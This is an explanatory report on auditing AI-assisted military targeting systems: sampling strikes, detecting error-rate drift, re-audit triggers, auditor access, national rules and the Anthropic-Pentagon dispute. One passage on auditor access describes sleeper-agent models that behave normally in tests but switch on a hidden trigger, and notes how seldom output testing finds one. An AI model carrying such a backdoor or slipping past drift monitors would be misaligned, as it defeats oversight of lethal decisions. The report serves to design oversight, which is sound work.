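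An allegation can also fail for lack of evidence. In November 2025 US forces carried out strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame, where residents and reporters described 10 to 12 civilian deaths. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* (2026), Africa Command concluded that the information did not meet its standard of a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that US responsibility is more likely than not. The command did not say whether it had interviewed relatives, hospital staff or other witnesses. Ground fighting in the area also made the cause of each death hard to establish. Complaints sometimes succeed, since the command has acknowledged harm in other Somali cases after first denying it.

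Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* (2022) proposed building audits into the targeting process after strikes. It argues that the US process is careful on paper, with lawyers involved at nearly every step, but that units had routinely bypassed it. Deliberate strikes, normally planned at least 24 hours ahead, go through the full process, while dynamic strikes, on targets that appear unexpectedly, go through a shorter version. The targeting manual does not explicitly cover self-defence strikes, and in the war against Islamic State, US forces claimed self-defence when the threat to them was unclear. Officers who expect an audit afterwards have less reason to mislabel a strike.

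Random selection would strengthen this deterrent. If auditors examine one strike in ten at random, a unit that wrongly labels 20 strikes as self-defence has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one of them examined. If auditors wait for complaints, the unit can expect to escape notice wherever nobody is able to complain.

Random selection would also let investigators estimate how many strikes harmed civilians. In a hypothetical campaign of 400 strikes, 40 harm civilians, but only 10 of those lead to a complaint. Investigators who only follow up complaints will find those 10 but won't know how many they missed. If they thoroughly examine 80 randomly chosen strikes, they should find about 8 that harmed civilians, which suggests a total of about 40, with a range of roughly 20 to 70. They could still investigate every complaint to find particular victims whom the sample would probably miss.

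The sample would include harmless strikes, which auditors need to identify causes. Suppose that in 30 of the 40 harmful strikes, staff relied on images more than a year old. If three-quarters of the harmless strikes also relied on images that old, auditors would have little reason to blame the images' age. If only a quarter did, old images would be a likely cause. Investigators who see only complaints cannot make this comparison. Auditors would also need it to judge whether AI software contributed to harmful strikes more often than to harmless ones.

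Auditors could also use the sample to check the military's own forecasts. Before a planned strike, staff estimate the risk of collateral damage, and according to Lawfare the system is designed to keep that risk below 10 per cent, or 1 per cent for critical infrastructure. If the forecasts were accurate, fewer than one in ten strikes cleared under the 10 per cent limit would harm civilians. A higher rate would show that the estimates were too low, even if officers had followed every step of the procedure.

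As with samples of recommendations, cases that nobody can settle may distort the result. In territory that al-Shabaab controls, auditors may have only drone video of a collapsed roof, which would not show anyone underneath. If they record such strikes as harmless, their estimate will be too low. The military would also have to adopt such audits voluntarily because, as Hudson points out, no rule requires a pause or an independent audit even after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

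## What happens to an audit when the system changes

Auditors who sample a year of strikes may be examining several different systems, because the software, its data and its users all change during a year. Every other audit finding can become outdated for the same reason. If auditors of the invented city system measured a precision of 90 per cent in March, that figure applies to the model, data, city and officers of that month. Whether it still holds in June depends on which of these have changed.

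### Six changes that make a finding out of date

| Change | Finding that lapses | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier installs a new model version | Precision, misses and every test of the model's answers | Engineers, from the version number |
| Developers retrain the model on battlefield data | The same findings, and any test whose cases went into the training | The developers, if they record which cases they used |
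| Staff connect a new data feed | The data audit, and precision wherever the feed affects scores | The staff who maintain the connection |
| Conditions in the city change | Precision and misses, although the software is identical | Analysts who compare recommendations with ground truth |
| Staff use the system for a new purpose | The choice of tests and pass marks, and any legal review | Someone who compares the approved use with what staff do |
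| Officers come to trust the system | The share of errors that officers catch | Nobody, unless auditors repeat the exercise with planted errors |

Engineers can at least see from a new version number that something has changed, though not how much. Shrinking a model to save memory can matter as much as replacing it, as the drop in Llama-3.2-3B's legal compliance showed. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model or converting it for another platform.

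Learning is partly random, so the manual warns that retraining a model on the same data may produce a different one. A model can also learn its users' mistakes from new data. Suppose developers treat every recommendation that officers approved as a correct example. An officer approved the bakery as a depot, so the retrained model learns to classify bakeries as depots. It will then agree with the officers more often, but its precision will fall.

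A new data feed can raise scores for bad reasons. Suppose a garage scores 0.6 on drone video alone. After staff add phone locations, it scores 0.9, because a militant's phone passes it on a bus every morning. The image-reading software has not changed, so auditors who repeated the image test would find nothing wrong.

The fourth change in the table is distribution shift, in which new conditions make a system's inputs differ from those in its training or tests. For example, snow can cover the tracks that a system uses to recognise vehicles. People can also cause a shift on purpose. Fighters who realise that the army attacks buildings with lorries outside may start moving weapons in delivery vans.

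When staff find a new purpose for a system, the change may leave no technical trace, and it is easy to overlook because each user adds only a small step. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but its operators experimented with it and began using it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this "intention creep". They argue that a system approved for one use may fall outside its legal review once its function changes, so a single review before deployment is not enough.

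The records can also fail to show that officers are trusting the system more. Suppose that in March the city system makes 10 mistakes a day and officers catch 8 of them, so 2 get through. By June it makes 20 mistakes a day and officers catch only 8 of them, so 12 get through. The log shows 8 rejections a day in both months, although six times as many mistakes reach the commander. The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, but a test before fielding evaluates users who are still new to the system.

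### How monitoring works

Monitoring means checking a system regularly after approval to see whether its results have changed. In the invented city, the auditors want to know whether the error rate has risen from 10 per cent to 20 per cent.

The comparison starts with a baseline, the error rate expected if nothing had changed. The March sample gave 10 per cent, but because of sampling error the true rate could have been from about 7 to 14 per cent.

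Next the auditors take a random sample of the recommendations made after the suspected change and establish what each object really was. If half the sample came from before the change, the measured error rate would be about 15 per cent, and they would be less likely to notice it.

They then test whether the new error rate is higher than the baseline by more than chance would explain. They have to decide beforehand how often they can accept being wrong. A common choice is a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80 per cent chance of noticing if the rate really has doubled. The standard formula for the number of cases is

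n = ((1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1))² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of noticing a real change. The two square roots measure how much results vary from case to case at each error rate. The denominator is the size of the change, so a smaller change requires many more cases.

Finally, the auditors set the number of errors that triggers an alarm. They would expect about 7 errors in 69 cases at the old rate and 14 if the rate has doubled. With a threshold of 11 errors, the alarm has an 8 per cent chance of going off when nothing has changed and an 84 per cent chance when the rate has doubled. With a threshold of 12, the chances are 4 and 75 per cent. If the auditors ran the test every fortnight, a threshold of 11 would cause about two false alarms a year and a threshold of 12 about one.

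The rule of 11 depends on an accurate baseline. If the true error rate had been 13 per cent all along, the rule would give a false alarm in 28 per cent of fortnights. An overall test can also miss a local problem. Suppose the number of wrong recommendations from the harbour rises from 3 to 6 of the 10 made each day. The city's overall error rate rises only from 10 to 13 per cent, so by the same calculation the alarm would not sound in 72 per cent of fortnights, even though most of the harbour's recommendations are wrong. Auditors would have to monitor the harbour separately.

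Headquarters also needs a way to respond to an alarm. The manual mentions automatic alerts, ways to disengage a system, and the ability to return to earlier versions or "safer modes". Returning to an earlier version helps if the new one is at fault. If the fighters have changed their habits, the old version will be just as wrong, and headquarters would need a safer mode, such as having a second analyst check every target.

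### Why missing ground truth sets the delay

At 100 recommendations a day, the city system produces 69 cases within the first day. The auditors cannot use them until they know what the objects really were. If they can establish this for only five recommendations a day, they need 14 days to collect 69 usable cases. The system makes 10 more mistakes a day than before, so by then it has made about 140 extra wrong recommendations.

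| Recommendations with ground truth each day | Days to collect 69 cases | Extra wrong recommendations by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 690 |
| 5 | 14 | 140 |
| 20 | 4 | 40 |
| 69 | 1 | 10 |

Better statistics would help only a little. In a sequential test, the auditors update the result after each case and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the error rate has doubled, this test needs about 45 cases on average, which cuts the delay from 14 days to 9. Confirming 20 cases a day instead of 5 would cut it from 14 days to 4, even without a sequential test.

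In war, ground truth depends on things auditors do not control. Troops may reach a building weeks after an air strike, or never. An intercepted conversation may reveal what the building contained. If each answer takes ten days to arrive, the 14 days become 24 and the number of extra wrong recommendations becomes 240.

The cases that auditors can confirm are also unlikely to be typical. When a bomb hits an ammunition store, the drone films a second explosion and analysts mark the recommendation correct, but video of a strike on a bakery may show only a collapsed roof, which leaves the error unconfirmed. If correct recommendations are twice as likely to be confirmed as wrong ones, auditors would see a rise in the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent as a rise from about 5 to 11 per cent. They would need about 117 cases to detect it, which would take 24 days.

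The same delay in detecting a change lets more errors through when the software is faster. If the Maven Smart System's error rate rose from 10 to 20 per cent at its reported earlier pace of 1,000 targets a day, it would make 1,400 more wrong recommendations in 14 days. According to Military Times, Steve Feldstein asked at the September 2026 congressional hearing "to what extent is the Pentagon collecting data and verifying the target accuracy" of thousands of strikes. Without that work, the Pentagon could not test its own systems for such a rise in errors.

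Retraining and auditing use the same scarce cases. The manual requires testers to keep a test set that shares no cases with the training data and that developers never see. If the city's developers use three of the five cases confirmed each day to retrain the model, the auditors have two left and need 35 days to notice a doubled error rate.

### Checks that need less ground truth

Auditors can watch the inputs instead of the results. Suppose that normally 30 of the city's 100 daily recommendations rely on night video, and one day 60 do. A jump that large would almost never happen by chance, so the auditors would know within a day that something had changed. The manual requires testers to enable "timely detection of data drift".

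An alarm that detects changed inputs cannot show whether the system has become less accurate. A switch to night video, for example, could trigger the alarm even if the model reads night video well. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same. Suppose fighters abandon 50 warehouses and traders move in. Lorries still arrive at night, so the scores do not change, but none of the buildings is a military objective any longer. The auditors could learn this only by finding out what the warehouses contain.

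A new model version is easier to check because auditors can compare it with the old one. The manual's glossary describes differential testing, which treats disagreement between similar programs as a sign of a fault. In the city, headquarters could keep using the old version while the new one runs in the background on the same data, so nobody would act on mistakes that only the new version makes. Suppose the two agree on 80 of each day's 100 recommendations. Any difference in the number of errors must come from the 20 that each version recommends alone, so analysts need to check only those. If 1 of the old version's 20 is wrong and 11 of the new version's 20 are, analysts would probably notice after checking 20 to 25 cases in all, which would take about five days.

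Running the new version on the 300 cases from the March audit, for which the answers are known, is a worthwhile check that takes an afternoon, but it cannot replace those five days. All 300 cases are objects that the old version recommended, so the check cannot identify which objects the new version will add to the list. The city has also changed since March.

### How fast the software changes

In its January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for forces to have the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". It also called for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" and for feedback from operators "within days not years". Operators can quickly report that a tool is slow or confusing, but they usually cannot report within days that a warehouse they attacked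 belonged to a civilian business.

The military may lag behind a release by at most 30 days, but how often a model changes depends on its supplier. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the department signed agreements in May 2026 with eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks. If a targeting system used models from four suppliers, and each released a new one every three months, some part of the system would change every 23 days on average. In the invented city, auditors who needed 14 days to notice a doubled error rate would have about 9 days left before the next change.

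The services had been much slower than the memo requires. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that permission to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army requires a separate assessment for each setting, so a model approved for an office network is not automatically permitted to run in the field. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, doubts that the memo's board for removing barriers will be enough, because it deals with obstacles one at a time after they arise.

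The memo also orders monthly reports on deployment speed and operational cycle time, and measures of usage and "mission impact", but it does not require a measure of how often the systems are wrong. Unless someone counts accuracy as part of mission impact, a program office could therefore meet the speed targets with a model that had become less accurate.

The hurried retraining of Maven's algorithms after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 shows why armies want frequent updates. Ukraine has since collected its own data, including through OCHI, a system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had stored two million hours of footage since 2022, which developers could use to train AI.

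Auditors can check some models trained on such footage fairly quickly. A tank in a field is recognisable as a tank, and another drone may film it burning. Similar footage of a city warehouse shows much less about what people kept inside, so rapid retraining that works for vehicles at the front would be harder to check in the invented city.

### Re-audit triggers

A re-audit trigger is a change, defined in advance, that suspends a system's approval until someone has checked it again. The US military has a written rule of this kind. The 2024 manual requires program managers to set criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding, and it requires test plans to include monitoring for changes in the design or the environment. The manual does not specify the criteria, so a manager could set them so high that no change would trigger a test.

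The manual's rule also excludes generative AI, including language models, until suitable test procedures mature. The 2026 memo calls for forces to receive these models within 30 days, so the fastest-changing part of a system like Maven falls outside the rule. The memo's board could probably waive some of the manual's other requirements.

Officials have long known that the old way of testing does not suit software that keeps changing. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), argues that fixed test configurations are obsolete for systems designed to keep evolving and that testing has to continue after fielding.

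Congress has ordered a broader assessment. According to Lawfare's summary, the 2026 defence act requires the department to write a framework that includes testing procedures and "compliance with ethical principles", and to apply it to all major AI systems. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI legislation, lists 2028 as the deadline for the assessments and 2030 as the year the responsible team disbands. If the team assesses a system only once, in 2027, its finding will cover only the models in use that year.

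A May 2026 subcommittee proposal in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* comes closer to a re-audit rule. It would make the department update its policy on AI that supports or recommends the use of force, including systems for developing targets. The policy would need timelines for periodic review and procedures for "material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". That list covers most of the changes in the table above, but not users' growing trust in the system.

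In its summary, the subcommittee promises "rapid revalidation" of changed systems, but the clause on material changes calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding" them. An official could satisfy the clause with a procedure that is mostly about speed. A neighbouring section would write the 30-day goal into law for the department's shared AI platforms. It would also require a registry of each system's versions and performance, which would help auditors find out which model was in use on a given day.

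"Material" is a weak trigger because the people who made a change would usually decide whether it counts. Triggers work better if a clerk could apply them. For the city system, they might be a new version number, a new data source, a recommendation outside the approved districts, a score threshold below 0.7, or 11 errors among 69 checked cases. Each trigger should lead auditors to repeat only the affected tests. For a new district, they would need a fresh sample from that district but would not need to retest how the software reads Arabic.

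Small declines can add up without setting off even an exact trigger. Suppose headquarters rejects any update that lowers precision by more than two percentage points from the previous version. Ten updates that each lowered it by one point would all be accepted, and precision would fall from 90 to 80 per cent. The auditors should therefore compare every version with the one they originally approved. They can do this only if they can repeat the original audit, and Blanchard and colleagues criticise the Australian method for not specifying the process that would make it repeatable.

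### Change plans approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices face the same problem, since software that reads X-rays also improves with new data. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers of AI-enabled devices to describe the changes they plan, explain how they will develop, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The device has to keep its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan needs a new application.

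A plan for the city system might look like this:

| | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new audit first |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Monthly retraining on images from the approved districts | A model from a different supplier |
| Data | Newer images from the same drones | A new kind of source, such as phone locations |
| Use | Vehicles and storage sites in the approved districts | People as targets, or a new district |
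| Settings | A higher score threshold | A lower threshold or a daily quota |

Before each allowed change, the developers would test the new version on cases they had never seen and on every known hospital and school. They would then run it alongside the old version for five days. The plan would state the pass marks, and the old version would stay installed in case the new one failed later.

The medical model only partly transfers to military systems. A hospital often learns from a biopsy or a later scan whether the software was right, so a device maker can promise to measure performance after each update. An army can promise this only where it can find out whether its system was right. Commercial language models add another difficulty because the supplier decides what to change and may not explain it. The army could not describe the change in advance, only set the tests that any replacement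 must pass.

Tests would also have to be comparable between services. Courtney reports that each service sets its own standards for sufficient evidence, including sample sizes, so one service's approval carries no formal weight with another. Services label their data differently, and testers may have to reformat their test cases to check another service's model. Shared labels and standards would shorten re-approval without removing any test.

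### The cost of waiting

Slow re-approval can leave troops with worse software, as people who want faster updates argue. Suppose a new version would cut the city system's mistakes from 10 a day to 5. If re-approval takes 90 days, the low end of Courtney's range for network permission, the old version makes 450 mistakes that the new one would have avoided. If headquarters instead installs the update at once and it is a bad one that doubles mistakes to 20 a day, auditors with five confirmed cases a day would probably notice after about 14 days and 140 extra mistakes. On these numbers, waiting 90 days makes sense only if more than three in four updates are bad.

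The argument is much weaker against a short check. Running the two versions side by side for five days leads to 25 avoidable mistakes if the update is good and prevents about 140 if it is bad, so it is worth doing if more than about 15 per cent of updates are bad. The check also does less harm when the developers can fix a fault before anyone relies on the software.

These sums count all mistakes equally, but some are more serious than others. A version that recommends hospitals as targets should not go into service even if it makes fewer mistakes overall, and testing it on known hospitals takes only hours. Assaad and Dorsey add that commercial developers often release software early and correct errors in later updates, which they consider harder to justify where errors kill people.

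An audit can become outdated even if the software doesn't change. For example, the system's precision may fall if fighters switch from lorries to vans. If an update is urgent, a commander could approve it before testing is complete for a fixed period, such as 14 days, while a second analyst checks every target and the old version runs alongside the new one. The approval should end automatically unless the tests are complete, because otherwise a busy headquarters has little reason to finish them.

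## Who audits, and what they are allowed to see

A re-audit trigger works only if somebody is entitled to carry out the audit and can get the evidence. In the invented city, the system's developers could start the same afternoon, but they wrote the rule about lorries at night, so they are the people least likely to question it. A university researcher who suspected that the system was listing bakeries as depots might not even be able to confirm that the system existed.

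An audit is internal if the organisation that builds or uses the system carries it out, and external if someone else does. This distinction is less clear in armed forces, because a test office in the defence ministry is outside the project but answers to the minister who wants the system in service. It is more useful to ask what the auditors may see and who could punish them for an unwelcome finding.

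### Levels of access

Auditors who see only outputs either receive the city's 3,000 recommendations or submit their own test files and read the answers. With independent ground truth, they can measure precision and compare districts, but they usually can't explain the results. If errors around the harbour double in May, the cause could be a retrained model or a new feed of phone data, and the list of recommendations may look much the same in both cases.

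Deliberate tampering is especially hard to detect from a model's outputs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models altered to behave normally in tests but differently when a particular trigger appears. Suppose the trigger is one of the 100 million possible eight-digit map references. Auditors who try 10,000 at random have a one in 10,000 chance of hitting it.

Auditors with access to the model and its training data can search the data directly for altered examples. They can also see how the developers labelled people and buildings, and might find that civil defence workers were labelled as militants, as reportedly happened with Lavender. The model and training data do not show who approved each target or whether anyone opened the images.

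An auditor who has only operational records, such as settings, review times, strike logs and legal files, can show, for example, that officers approved a target list without reading it, but not why the software gave a bakery on that list a high score.

Some faults can be found only by an auditor who has access to two kinds of evidence. In the earlier example of a model that learned its users' mistakes, the training data contain a bakery labelled as a depot, and the approval log shows that the label came from an officer who never opened the file. The supplier often holds the training data and the army the approval log, so each could audit its own records and find nothing wrong.

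### Four kinds of auditor

The team that develops the system knows it best and can test it daily, so it is well placed to notice, for example, that a test case has slipped into the training data. But a bad result delays the team's own project, and Mökander and Floridi require ethics-based auditors to be independent of day-to-day management, which would rule the team out. Its tests are better used as evidence in someone else's audit.

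A separate military office can be more detached. In the United States, Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than program managers would report on how equipment performs with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The director's office wrote the 2024 manual on testing AI. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts that left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. He argued that it was doing redundant work beyond its legal duties. His argument has some merit for aircraft, which the services test at length themselves, but it is less convincing for AI systems, because the manual calls for monitoring to continue after fielding and every new model adds to the work.

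An inspector general can demand records that a project team would rather withhold, and can find failings that no software test would reveal, as one did in the 2026 report on the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme. But an inspector general's independence has limits. US law lets the defence secretary stop an audit to protect national security if it needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, both of which targeting involves, although the secretary must give Congress the reasons. President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

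Parliaments can change the law or withhold money, which no other auditor can do, but they depend on others for information. The GAO's survey of ten AI projects, for example, gave the US Congress facts that the department had not volunteered. Members can also question suppliers, but Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and to work with the White House on them. A company that wants to keep its contracts may answer more cautiously if the White House knows what Congress has asked.

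Outsiders, such as journalists, human rights organisations and UN investigators, can publish most freely but have the least access. They speak to witnesses whom the military may never contact, including Barakat, the farm labourer who lost an arm near Barisha. Almost everything they know about the software comes from leaks. The public learned of Lavender's sample check because officers talked to a reporter, and staff who have a reason to talk are not a random sample.

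| Auditor | Usual access | Independence | Well placed to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing team | Model, training data, test results | Low | Coding errors, contaminated test sets | A wrong definition that it wrote itself |
| Separate military office | Test results and exercises with troops | Moderate | Failures with ordinary users in realistic conditions | Changes after fielding, if it is short of staff |
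| Inspector general or parliament | Records on demand, within security limits | High in law, weaker in practice | Skipped checks, empty posts, rules that nobody follows | Faults inside a model |
| Outsiders | Strike sites, witnesses, leaks | High | Civilian harm that officials did not record | Which strikes used the software, and why it erred |

### Secrecy and its partial remedies

Armed forces have good reasons to hide how a targeting system works. Fighters who knew what raises a building's score would avoid doing it. A published list of data sources could reveal which phones an army can intercept, and their users would throw them away.

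These reasons apply much less to an overall result. An enemy can do little with the knowledge that 270 of 300 sampled recommendations were correct. Detailed results are harder to release. A figure like Maven's accuracy in bad weather, which was below 30 per cent, would help an enemy decide when to move its vehicles, but a legislator would need the same figure to ask whether anyone should use the system in fog. Another problem with secrecy is that the officials who classify an audit may be the ones it embarrasses.

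One remedy is to give outside auditors security clearance, so that they can examine the model, the data and the strike logs without making them public. But the vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the company's case against the Pentagon. An auditing firm that applied only when a new system appeared would probably not start work until the model had been updated several times. Cleared auditors also depend on the government for permission to work and to publish. The public has to trust their conclusions, which is easier if the auditors have a fixed term and can report directly to a parliamentary committee.

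Another remedy is to publish the criteria before anyone runs the test. A ministry could announce that the city system must reach 98 per cent precision in every district, with unsettled cases counted as errors. This reveals almost nothing about the method and stops the owner from choosing a pass mark afterwards, but it does not show whether the system passed.

A redacted summary can still be informative. The Pentagon's censored report on the Vincennes gave a useful account of a single disaster within weeks. For a system audit, the essential facts are the sample size, the definition of a correct recommendation, the number of unsettled cases and the result, all of which fit in a paragraph.

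Officials can still mislead by choosing which summaries to release. Suppose the city system's true precision is 90 per cent all year and auditors check 100 cases each month. Sampling error alone moves the monthly result by about three percentage points either way. If headquarters publishes only the best four months, they will average about 93 per cent, although the system was no better in those months. Fixing the publication schedule in advance prevents this, provided that a missing report is treated as a warning.

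### What national rules require

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They can refuse approval, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, so the Gospel or Lavender could enter US service without this review.

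Congress has also strengthened its oversight of autonomous weapons. According to Lawfare, the defence act for fiscal 2026 gives it more insight into the department's use of these weapons, including the legal analysis. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists the provision on waivers for autonomous weapons among the act's notable parts. Members of Congress may therefore learn more about a weapon that fires by itself than about an AI-generated target list that an officer approves in 20 seconds.

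Section 1533 of the act covers decision support through the standard assessment of major AI systems described earlier. The text that AGORA reproduces requires less independence than its title, "Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight", implies. The Chief Digital and AI Officer must lead the team that writes the framework, and that officer's office is also under orders to deliver new models within 30 days of release. The act names technology and acquisition officials as members, but not the operational test office or the inspector general, though the secretary may add others. In choosing which organisations will lead on each type of application, the secretary must consider their expertise, their stake in the area and their ability to set standards. The secretary does not have to consider whether they are independent of the users, so a targeting organisation could end up setting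 the standard for its own software.

A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, it is tied to a sensitive information system, and it supports operations or other departmental work. The number of users is a poor guide to the danger, because a small team with decision-support software can replace a much larger one. A specialised targeting tool with 300 users could do great harm and fall below the threshold, while a personnel tool with 500 could qualify. Maven is probably large enough to meet the threshold.

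The act sets dates of 1 June 2026 for creating the team, 1 January 2027 for choosing the lead organisations, 1 June 2027 for the framework and 1 January 2028 for the assessments. The secretary must brief the defence committees on progress within 30 days of each step, but the section does not require the secretary to tell them which systems failed. The team must develop a process for approving uses of AI, but the section does not give it the power to withdraw approval from a system already in service.

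Congress can stop a system directly. Section 1532 of the same act bans the department from using AI from DeepSeek and other Chinese sources, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban is based on who made the model rather than on an audit of what it does.

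Intelligence agencies supply much of the data behind a target, and Lawfare reports that they have a separate duty to track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of the AI they buy or build. Each agency does its own tracking, so this is an internal audit. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 proposals for the next defence act include a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The programme could help auditors compare faults across commands, as the Pentagon's abandoned civilian-harm platform was supposed to do, but it is only a proposal and does not require anyone to report.

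Britain's main text is JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI published in November 2024. Unlike the American directive, it applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons. Each major defence organisation has to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the more serious a project's ethical risk, the more senior the person who has to accept it. That person can hold up the project by refusing, but all these people belong to the ministry that wants the capability. When the ministry published its AI principles in 2022, it also described an ethics panel that included outside experts, but the panel's role was only to advise.

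Australia's rules on AI for civilian agencies exempt the defence portfolio, which has had its own Defence AI Policy since March 2026. A department can rewrite its own policy, so a stronger basis for stopping a system is the Article 36 treaty duty to review new weapons, which binds both Australia and Britain. The 2020 Australian method assigns each ethical risk to a named person, but it came from a workshop and cannot authorise that person to halt a system.

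The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. National regulators can order a company to correct or withdraw a civilian product, but the Act gives them no such power over a targeting system. If an army passed the city system to the police to search for smugglers, the Act would apply to that new use. European lawmakers justified the exclusion partly on the grounds that national security remains each member state's responsibility and that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. That is a reasonable account of legal powers, but international law does not provide an inspector for these systems.

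| Rules | Do they cover software that only advises? | Who may stop a system? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Senior officials, for most autonomous weapons |
| US defence act for 2026, section 1533 | Yes, for major systems | The section names nobody; the defence secretary keeps general authority |
| UK's JSP 936 | Yes | The officials who must accept the ethical risk |
| Article 36 review in Australia and Britain | Disputed | The government, which may not use a weapon that would be unlawful |
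| EU AI Act | Not if the use is exclusively military | No EU authority; each national government decides |

Under any of these rules, military commanders can also refuse to use a system, but none of the rules gives an auditor outside the government the power to stop one.

### What a supplier can see

The Defense Innovation Unit treats a supplier's refusal to allow audits as a red flag. This is sound advice, since a customer who cannot examine the model has to rely on the supplier's claims about its quality. The advice does not cover what a supplier may check about its customer, but the Anthropic dispute has produced an unusually detailed public account of this.

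The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model for national security work, since March 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it hands over the model. The company cannot then read the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. A deployed model stays the same until a newly trained one replaces it. Before each replacement goes into use, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host it run their own tests. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not supervise these tests but responds to feedback.

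Anthropic is therefore well placed to find faults in the model but could not discover that an officer had used it to justify bombing a bakery. Its usage restrictions are contractual, and it has no technical way to detect a breach. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything. If the Pentagon's own auditors can see the scores, they can use them to choose which prompts to examine first.

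### The two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its terms already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Neither of the two remaining restrictions would clearly prevent military staff from using Claude to rank targets for a person to approve. If officers approved the list without reading it, it would be debatable whether this was autonomous warfare, and Anthropic would not know it was happening.

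The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The label lets the department exclude a company from sensitive contracts.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that an elected government answers to voters for how its forces fight, while a company that sets terms stricter than the law makes part of that decision without answering to them. Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo justified the designation, also claimed that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, in a December 2025 meeting, the company had said officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Having to call a supplier during an attack would be a real problem, but the military could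 solve it by agreeing the exceptions beforehand or choosing another supplier.

Michael's technical claims were weaker. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a war, but the government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic had access to it after deployment. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

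Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He said the company proposed its limits because it knew how its models fail, not because it doubted the department's expertise in running operations. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. A maker's warning about a known weakness deserves attention, whether the product is an AI model or a bomb fuse. The case for the surveillance limit is different because it rested partly on a political judgement that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon could fairly reply that changing the law is up to Congress.

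### The courts disagree, so far

On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also held that the designation did not fit the law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She noted that the government's record did not explain why tests before deployment would fail to catch hidden biases.

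On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

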